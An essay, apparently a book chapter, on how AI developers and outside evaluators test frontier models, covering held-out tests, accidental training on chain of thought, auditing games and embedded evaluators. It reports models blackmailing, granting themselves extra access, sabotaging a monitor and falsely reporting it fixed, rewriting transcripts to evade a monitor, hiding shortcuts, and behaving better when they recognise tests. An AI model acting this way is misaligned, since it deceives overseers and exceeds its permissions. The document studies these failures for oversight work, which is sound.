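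Anthropic had also left some bad behaviour largely alone. Its researchers didn't understand why Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in some tests. The only targeted fix available was to train on examples like the test itself, which they rejected as too narrow. The co-author first said that Anthropic had not tried to fix the model's excessive initiative either, but later retracted this because Anthropic had done some mitigation.

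The other co-author disputed this description of the stopping rule, saying that Anthropic's rule was closer to continuing until no remaining problem seemed severe enough to delay the launch. If a test had strongly influenced training, the team relied more on other tests, but the co-author admitted that there were "no evals that we intentionally ignored until the end". They also argued that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up in at least one of the earlier snapshots.

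The published results support the co-authors on the stopping rule, because a company that trained until every test passed would have had no blackmail to report. But they don't show which result would have stopped the release. Relying less on heavily used tests is sensible, but outsiders can't check how consistently the team did so, and the retraction shows that even insiders can misremember what they fixed. The argument about earlier snapshots is strongest when the deception is clumsy. The first co-author agreed that these methods would not be enough for future models that can fake good behaviour.

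nostalgebraist suggested saving some tests until the end of training, and saw the difficulty with this. If the model fails, the developer will try to fix it, and the saved test will have guided training after all. A developer would need a fresh sealed test for each attempt at release.

### What Anthropic holds out now

By April 2026 Anthropic had a more explicit system. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, describes three layers modelled on training, development and held-out data:

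| Layer | What it contains | What developers may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Examples and exercises unlike the tests | Train on it |
| Small fixed test | A recreation of a problem that somebody found | Try fixes against it repeatedly |
| Outer layer | Alignment audits, and monitoring during training and use | Look for problems, but not train on it or try fixes against it |

In one case, Claude models were refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance between two existing sets of training data, which had taught the models to refuse prompts written in a certain style. Correcting the imbalance reduced the refusals without any training on safety research requests. The fix for blackmail took several months and used data very different from the blackmail test. Anthropic has held off on fixing some other problems,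 such as unwanted whistleblowing, because it hasn't studied their causes closely enough.

Mythos Preview needed a larger correction. Anthropic's staff had begun using early versions, some of which took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks, such as giving themselves more access than they should have had. Anthropic added training exercises that penalised this behaviour. It designed the exercises to differ from both its tests and the situations where staff had seen the problem, and it didn't check drafts of them against any evaluation. So if later versions behaved better in those situations, they had learned something more general than the right answer to a test.

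This is a clear improvement on the arrangement for Claude 4, although the outer layer still influences training to some extent. Anthropic acknowledges that it acts on what its audits and monitors find. Like the "high-level insights" that Google's assurance group passes on, each finding shows developers which problem to work on.

To keep public test sets out of its training data, Anthropic excludes files that contain a canary string, a unique marker that a test's creators add so that developers can find copies. Even so, a company can lose track of what it trained on. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 stated that the company had trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. Anthropic then corrected the card to say that it had combined the public training and test questions, reshuffled them and trained on the result.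 The first version's chart also showed scores on the public test questions, at least some of which were in that training data. Anthropic replaced those scores with results from a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

Staff found Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour while using it for complicated work inside Anthropic, not through the company's prepared tests. Anthropic admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first gave the model to staff. Real use makes a good held-out test because nobody wrote it in advance. But Mythos Preview was already acting on Anthropic's own systems during this use, whereas a hospital can run a sepsis model silently before anyone relies on it.

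The three layers separate material rather than people, and Anthropic's own researchers run the main alignment audit, though others review the conclusions. An internal stress-testing team and METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report with access to extra evidence. Anthropic reports that both endorsed its estimate of the risk but doubted some of the argument and evidence. METR also reviewed part of the August 2026 report, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on Anthropic's report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

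### When the reward could see the reasoning

Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and researchers read that reasoning for signs that the model is cheating or hiding something. The reasoning is useful evidence only if training hasn't taught the model what to write in it.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the scorer can see the model's reasoning and gives a low score when the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model can raise its score by no longer cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. A researcher who reads the reasoning afterwards can't tell which happened.

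Anthropic tried to hide the reasoning from the scorer, but a technical error exposed it in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes (attempts at a task). The error occurred only in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Separately, Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on some examples from earlier models' transcripts, and it had chosen those examples with filters that had access to the reasoning.

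Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the model, but considers it plausible that Mythos Preview became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing down the steps. In one test, a model has to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. When writing long reasoning, earlier models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. The error may have contributed to this, but Mythos Preview is much more capable in general, and the test can't separate the two causes.

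Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) One is the 8% error. Another, which was earlier and much smaller, affected Opus 4.6 near the end of its training. In the third, the scorer could see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. Redwood argues that a company that can't reliably carry out its training plan can't fully trust its safety assessments either, and that the danger will grow as AI systems take over more of the development work.

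Redwood doesn't treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning when it argued that the model was safe, and it praises the company for disclosing them. Redwood suspects that Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models, but doesn't think the incidents are the main cause. Claude sometimes thinks in the answer itself, which training does score, and it may carry habits learned there over to its private reasoning.

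Google describes a similar accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, it mistakenly subjected the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed the shortcuts it no longer mentioned.

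The effect on Claude may well be smaller, because Google's penalty specifically targeted shortcuts, whereas Anthropic's error let various scorers see the reasoning without necessarily penalising what it revealed. Anthropic has published no comparable before-and-after figures, so Google's numbers can't be used to estimate the effect on Claude.

Anthropic tested how well its training monitor holds up against a model that tries to evade it. It took records of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task, that the monitor reliably caught. It then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to look less suspicious. With one attempt at each, the model made some harder to detect, but all of them would still have triggered a severe warning.

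Anthropic then gave the model up to ten rounds, with five rewrites per round, and showed it the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of the examples fell below the warning level. The model got both feedback and many more attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Anthropic considers the setting unrealistically harsh because Anthropic doesn't train against this monitor. The setting would become more realistic if the monitor's judgments accidentally leaked into the reward, as the model's reasoning did.

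### Why the rule needed a technical check

Redwood speculates that several groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could have exposed the reasoning, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. This is plausible because such an error doesn't interrupt anyone's work. Training continues, scores rise, and everyone can sincerely believe that the company is following its rule. JPMorgan's unmet condition for its risk model caused trouble in much the same way.

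A person could have looked for the error by reading exactly what the scorer received in a random sample of episodes. The error affected 8% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would include about eight affected ones and have about a 0.02% chance of including none. The earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so someone would have to read roughly 30,000 episodes or more to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

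Redwood proposes an automatic check that could handle much larger samples. A program takes a finished attempt, changes only the written reasoning, and sends the edited attempt to the scorer. If the score changes by more than it normally varies between two scorings of the same attempt, the scorer is receiving the reasoning. The check could miss a scorer that receives the reasoning but rarely uses it, so people should still read some of the scorer's input.

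Anthropic could run this check on every new training task and block any that fails. It could also use one shared program to delete the reasoning before any scorer receives an attempt, so that task writers wouldn't have to remember the rule. Redwood estimates that noticing the error in the earlier models would have taken a few hours of work, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable process in a couple of weeks. Outsiders often underestimate engineering work, but even several months of it would have been a small burden compared with losing confidence in a way of monitoring a frontier model.

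### Hiding a fault for validators to find

An audit that finds nothing may mean that the model is safe or that the auditors missed something. Researchers can test the auditors by secretly giving a model a known fault. In a blind auditing game, one team trains the faulty model and another investigates it behind an information barrier.

In a 2025 game, one team trained a model with a hidden objective, and four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them identified it. The fourth, which had less access than the others, did not. Its limited access may well explain the failure, but with only four teams, skill or luck could also have mattered.

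The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried a harder version. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some of five models to underperform deliberately, and another team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Further training on a single correct example brought out the underperforming models' full ability. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. Training was still a good way to find out what the models could do, but a validator can use it only if the developer allows the model to be retrained.

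In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's audit. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. One was asked to repair a program that watches for AI misbehaviour. It made the program's detection functions return nothing, then reported that the program was fixed. They didn't train the saboteurs to hide from an audit. They added two benign models for comparison.

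An automated tool held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, based on about 700 instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide from the results which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time. Bowman put the chance that each model was a saboteur at more than 97% for the actual saboteurs and less than 50% for the benign models.

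The automated tool's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tool had correctly flagged most of the incriminating conversations individually, but they didn't stand out once it combined thousands of results. Suppose 2,000 conversations have an average concern score of 3 out of 10. If ten of them were rescored at 10 for blatant sabotage, the average would rise only to about 3.04. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

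The two benign models also behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic was selling, which raised the background level of concern. Treutlein and colleagues say the tool would have caught every saboteur if the benign models had behaved as well as those products. In other respects the game was easier than a real audit. Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage, and all three saboteurs sometimes committed it openly. The result is good evidence that the audit would catch a model that does this, but little evidence that it would catch one that hides its intentions.

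Bowman missed evidence even when the model was an open saboteur. When the researchers had one of the models continue the phrase "The next time I'm deployed," outside its usual role as an assistant, it wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic with vulnerabilities and backdoors. A validator can't run this test in an ordinary chat window, because the chat format keeps the model in its assistant role.

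Someone looking for an obvious fault mainly needs many realistic conversations and time to read the worst of them. To investigate whether a model is concealing something, validators also need to see its reasoning, examine its internal activity, and have permission to retrain it. Developers don't always provide this access. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the UK institute tested four models for sabotage of safety research, it could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's.

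### Models that recognise a test

A model can recognise a test even if the test questions were kept out of its training. It may notice that the company in the story is fictional, that the files look too tidy, or that someone has left a password where it could easily steal it. If it then behaves better than it would in real work, its score will be too high.

Training can make this worse. Redwood warns that a model trained on situations designed to tempt it, or on examples made the same way, may learn to recognise such situations. This gives Anthropic another reason to make its training exercises unlike its tests.

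Souly and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to recognise as tests. They started with Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the users and computer systems that another model deals with. Petri's simulated tools often looked fake, so the researchers studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and copied its tools and instructions. They then showed models pairs of records, one from real work at the institute and one from a simulation of similar work. The best model identified the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

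The models recognised the sabotage tests themselves more easily. A request to help make AI systems less attached to their own survival is unusual, even when the computer files look realistic. If similar requests also occur in real work, the model may be just as likely to treat those as tests, and the test is still fair. But many of the most dangerous situations have no equivalent in everyday work yet.

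A preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures count only what the models wrote. Petri can rewind a conversation and try a different approach if the model writes that it suspects a test. This helps make the test more convincing, but it may also favour conversations in which the model suspects a test without mentioning it. Souly and colleagues therefore report both how often a model voiced suspicion at any point and how often it did so in the final version of the conversation.

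The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models, although Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often openly refused to help with research they considered inappropriate. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage work only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it. Anthropic has the same difficulty when it selects audit conversations in which the model never mentions a test, and it says this is "far from enough" to rule out that the model recognized the test in a less obvious way.

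Anthropic also identified patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppressed them in Mythos Preview and repeated its alignment tests. The model became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions and misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little, which is some reassurance about these more serious behaviours. However, Anthropic has no direct evidence that suppression would expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, so it relies more on records of real use inside the company. Test recognition doesn't affect those records, but they include fewer extreme situations.

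The problem has grown since then. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. To produce these figures, an AI investigator examined each model's internal activity and an AI judge scored the findings. This method doesn't require the model to voice its suspicion, but it does rely on the judge interpreting the activity correctly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, already listed as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

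The figures come from Anthropic's system card, as discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post's main complaint is that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The size of the effect matters. Suppose, for example, that a model behaves badly in 2% of the situations it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it treats 43% of an audit as a test, the audit will find bad behaviour in about 1.1% of conversations. If it recognises nearly all the most tempting situations as tests, the audit could miss almost all the serious cases.

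Anthropic could publish how often each bad behaviour occurs with and without suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested, separately for ordinary and high-stakes situations. It should also suppress some unrelated internal activity for comparison, since interfering with a model can itself change its behaviour. An outside evaluator would need access to the model's internal activity to run the same comparison, and a sealed test like AVERI's does not provide that access.

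<!-- Note for the editor: S7 (the 2025 auditing-game paper) is unused, because its note leaves open whether the tool's bar on Anthropic's page about that work also covers the paper. The 2025 game is therefore told only in the outline given in the brief, without the details of the fourth team's access. -->

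## Evaluators inside AI companies: the arrangements of 2026

The sealed test of Gemini protected AVERI's prompts, but AVERI learned nothing from it about how Google had trained the model or what the model did inside the company. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to show some outsiders more. An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation that is given access inside an AI company to assess its models and practices.

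### Why testing the finished model was not enough

Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its public release, sometimes with less than a week to test it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. First, companies use their models internally long before selling them, and a badly behaved model could start running outside the company's control or tamper with the training of its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on procedures, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs and what staff do when an alarm goes off. Third, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

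Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers and wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in this argument. But it had a strong example from July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before OpenAI had a finished model, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

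An outside evaluator working inside OpenAI might not have prevented it either. Koch and two colleagues say in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), that OpenAI had already caught the agents breaking out of their confinement and still did not monitor their reasoning. Duball cites a New York Times report in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that staff concerns about the security of OpenAI's models had gone unheeded months earlier. If both accounts are right, OpenAI had people who saw the danger but lacked the influence that bank supervisors consider part of effective challenge. An embedded evaluator helps with this problem only if someone has to act on its findings or if it can publish them.

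### The promises of September

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September essay that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic would do this even if its rivals did not. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called employee-like access "a great idea". The heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also spoke in favour of embedding outsiders.

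On 29 September the White House published an accord signed by six companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Each promised to monitor its models, set up internal controls, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

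The accord commits companies to much less than Amodei asked for. A company could meet its commitment by paying a firm to read a few documents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text does not specify who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls to judge whether those controls work. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but he is right that the text omits these details.

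The accord also had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to convene the board committee by the January date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They are due a month before the standards, which gives them time to comment on the drafts, and they might end up helping to write them.

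### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun work inside the company. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

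On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own programme, which involves four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will examine training runs.

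Three of the arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about models subverting control | Internal tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training snapshots, data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
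| What the company can cut | Material in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |

The companies chose all of these evaluators. Whether they also pay them varies or is less clear. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the organisation nor its staff will take money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

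Control over the questions also differs. METR may choose its own priorities and experiments at OpenAI, but only within one training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This right is useful because readers can learn something from a refusal even without seeing the missing evidence.

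### Is it employee-like access?

METR's access at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's programme does not match what Altman endorsed, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research may speak freely with employees on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

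These limits matter because documents mostly help evaluators answer questions they already know to ask. An engineer in the canteen might mention that one group's training runs bypass the usual monitor, but Apollo could not publish that without either proving it independently or getting OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but not Altman's pledge. He is glad it exists, which seems fair, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it. Limited access can also be enough to answer a narrow question. To find misbehaviour in one training run, METR mainly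 needs snapshots of the model, records of its attempts and the monitor's reports. It will get all of these, but it could not use them to tell the public whether OpenAI as a whole is safe.

### What insiders from outside have already found

METR had tried out this kind of work before the September pledges. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which a model pursues its own goals, such as getting more computing power.

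According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR's David Rein worked inside Anthropic and looked for weaknesses that a model could exploit. He found overly broad permissions, unmonitored computing jobs, and monitors that were trivial to trick. He also found that the models were "comically bad" at key steps and so could not yet do meaningful damage. Someone who could only send prompts to the finished model would have had almost no chance of finding an unmonitored computing job. The study is the best evidence so far that inside access reveals things that sealed tests can't.

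METR has also checked Anthropic's own arguments. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion from Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

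This is a much better check than a second signature. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have approved the report, and Anthropic could have used the same weak survey for a later, more dangerous model.

In November METR reviewed the corresponding part of Anthropic's August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a lot of other confidential data.

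On the same day, METR published a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In it, the evaluators say that they could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could speed up other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

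Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing how to speed up AI research could do harm. But readers must trust METR's judgment on evidence that METR itself finds ambiguous. Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from this study, which covers much more than the narrow categories it described in October. Anthropic should make clear which rule will govern METR's later reports.

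### Testing a claim instead of a model

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI starts from statements that a developer would need to be true. Mowshowitz quotes the four that it will assess:

- Training did not reward models for subverting control.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, someone could detect it.

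Each claim needs different evidence. To check the first one, Apollo needs training data and records of what the scorers saw. An assessor with those records could have looked for the error that exposed Claude's reasoning to its scorers, but no test of the finished model would have shown that error directly.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the one about detection. Suppose a model tried to subvert its controls three times, and the monitors had an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt. The company would miss all three about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). If the monitors had an 80% chance of catching each attempt, it would miss all three less than 1% of the time. So "we have found no attempts" means little until someone has measured how often the monitors catch them, for example by planting staged attempts in the records and counting how many raise an alarm.

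Fixing the claims beforehand also makes it harder for either side to change the criteria after seeing the results, much as registration does for clinical trials. However, a developer could agree only to claims it expects to pass. Testing Apollo's four claims would not reveal, for instance, that a model gives dangerous biological advice, so other evaluators would have to test for that.

Apollo Research argues that an outsider can examine secret material and report only whether a developer's claim holds, which gives the developer credibility without revealing its methods. It accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders do. Outsiders can make up for some of this by specialising in studying deception and applying what they learn at one company to the next, but only if several companies give them access.

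### What counts as independent

On 18 September, between the leaders' pledges and the accord, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks companies to choose evaluators that they do not own, govern or do other significant business with, and never to make payment depend on the findings. It also asks them to:

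- admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public;
- limit redactions to matters such as intellectual property, privacy and security, for a limited time;
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- give evaluators the access of senior staff who do comparable work.

By these standards, Transluce's agreement does well on payment and on reaching OpenAI's board, because a board-level safety committee at the OpenAI Foundation will receive the uncut findings. It falls short on access. Its ban on publishing results about internal models is also much stricter than the letter allows, and internal use was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. Several signatories, including Transluce's chief executive, work for evaluation organisations, so the letter is partly a proposal for the terms of their own work.

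The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's standard for outside evaluations, as an example of fuller rules. Evaluators who follow AEF-1 disclose their funding, conflicts of interest and working conditions. METR used the AEF-1 checklist in its May report, and Transluce will use the standard to describe its working conditions at OpenAI.

Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. AEF-1 includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company being assessed or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous four years.

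One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November study, but the checklist still recorded a "no" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this. METR therefore told readers more than the question required, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks.

AEF-1 also bars the assessed company from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent Goodfire from doing the assessment. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Other objections are that the standard is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues, and that an evaluator's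 donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

After Bak-Coleman wrote that the forum's members were closely tied to the AI industry, people involved in the project responded by pointing to the AEF-1 standard. The forum concedes in its letter that its list is "not comprehensive" and that effective embedding will take far more work.

One more question would easily close the gap about past and future jobs. A strict ban would be harder, because few people can assess a frontier model and many of them learned how at an AI company. A sensible compromise is to require disclosure of past jobs going back several years, and to keep anyone negotiating for a job with the developer off the team that writes the conclusions.

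### Needing to be invited back

Disclosure does little to solve another problem that Bak-Coleman raises. An evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to be lenient, even if it takes no money.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so OpenAI will be deciding how much more access to give while Transluce decides how to word its first report. The prospect of further access could influence that wording even if nobody makes a threat, just as the prospect of keeping a client can influence a financial auditor.

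Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too small and has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with such close ties to a client would often have to withdraw from the audit.

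Amodei and Anthropic have compared embedding to the way supervisors work inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. A bank can't remove its supervisors, and they can order it to change, whereas METR can only publish. METR's reviews show that it is willing to criticise Anthropic in public, which is some evidence that its role is more than symbolic. But they don't show how it would behave if a finding threatened to delay an important release, because as far as the public knows it has not faced that situation.

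Employees also have something to lose. Two days after the accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The researchers deny exceeding their job mandates, and Koch reports that one says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Koch and the other writers support AI whistleblowers and take the researchers' side. Outsiders can't judge who is right, but an approved contact who has read about the case will probably hesitate to mention something awkward. Companies could reduce this fear by stating in writing what staff may tell evaluators and having someone outside management hear complaints.

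### From finding faults to fixing them

An evaluator who learns how a system fails will usually have ideas about how to improve it. Once the company adopts those ideas, the evaluator has helped configure the system and will be judging their own advice in the next report.

Goodfire has already crossed this line. Its work at OpenAI includes debugging training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be the most immediately useful of the four projects, but OpenAI should describe it as help with development and let someone else measure whether it worked. The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This shows how close the two companies are, though it doesn't suggest that Goodfire depends on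 OpenAI.

METR could face a milder form of the problem. It has stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring and provisionally agreed to assess it again. If OpenAI repairs the weaknesses METR reported, the second assessment will need attacks OpenAI has not seen, preferably designed by people who did not suggest the repairs.

METR handled its review of Anthropic's February report well in this respect. Anthropic planned to change the report in response to the criticism, so METR wrote an updated review that anticipated the changes. But it also published the original review and recommended that readers use the original. The public could therefore see how good Anthropic's reasoning had been before METR helped with it.

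### Letting someone else choose and pay

A company that selects and pays its own evaluator can choose a lenient one or stop paying. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes removing both powers by having Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms. The clearinghouse would assign a firm to each AI company that joined and fund the audits with fees from those companies.

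Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's monitors miss most staged attacks. Under OpenAI's present arrangement, the developer could choose a different auditor next time. A clearinghouse that gains nothing from a favorable report would instead give the auditor its next assignment and pay the fee. Assigning auditors centrally could also stop developers from approaching several firms and hiring whichever proposes the easiest test.

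The plan has weaknesses. Joining is optional, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out unless customers or the government insisted. The federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics, so auditors might come to depend on politicians instead of companies. It wants private firms to do the technical work partly for that reason. The developer would also still control the laptops, the passwords and the list of employees whom auditors may meet, so even an audit funded by a neutral body could be poor because the auditors had too little access.

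It also couldn't make the tests themselves good. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still notoriously difficult to build. An accreditation scheme introduced too early could require every auditor to use the same inadequate methods.

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

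Illinois has gone further than the White House accord. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

California and New York mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* in The Paypers (November 2026).

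Illinois's annual legal requirement removes one kind of pressure, because a developer it covers can't respond to a bad report by ending the audits, as it could with a pilot. The developer may still be able to change auditors, though, and a yearly audit of whether a company follows its own framework could miss that the framework is too weak. An audit with a fixed date is also better suited to checking rules and records than to catching a training run that goes wrong between audits, so embedded evaluators would still be useful.

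### Who was watching the boundary?

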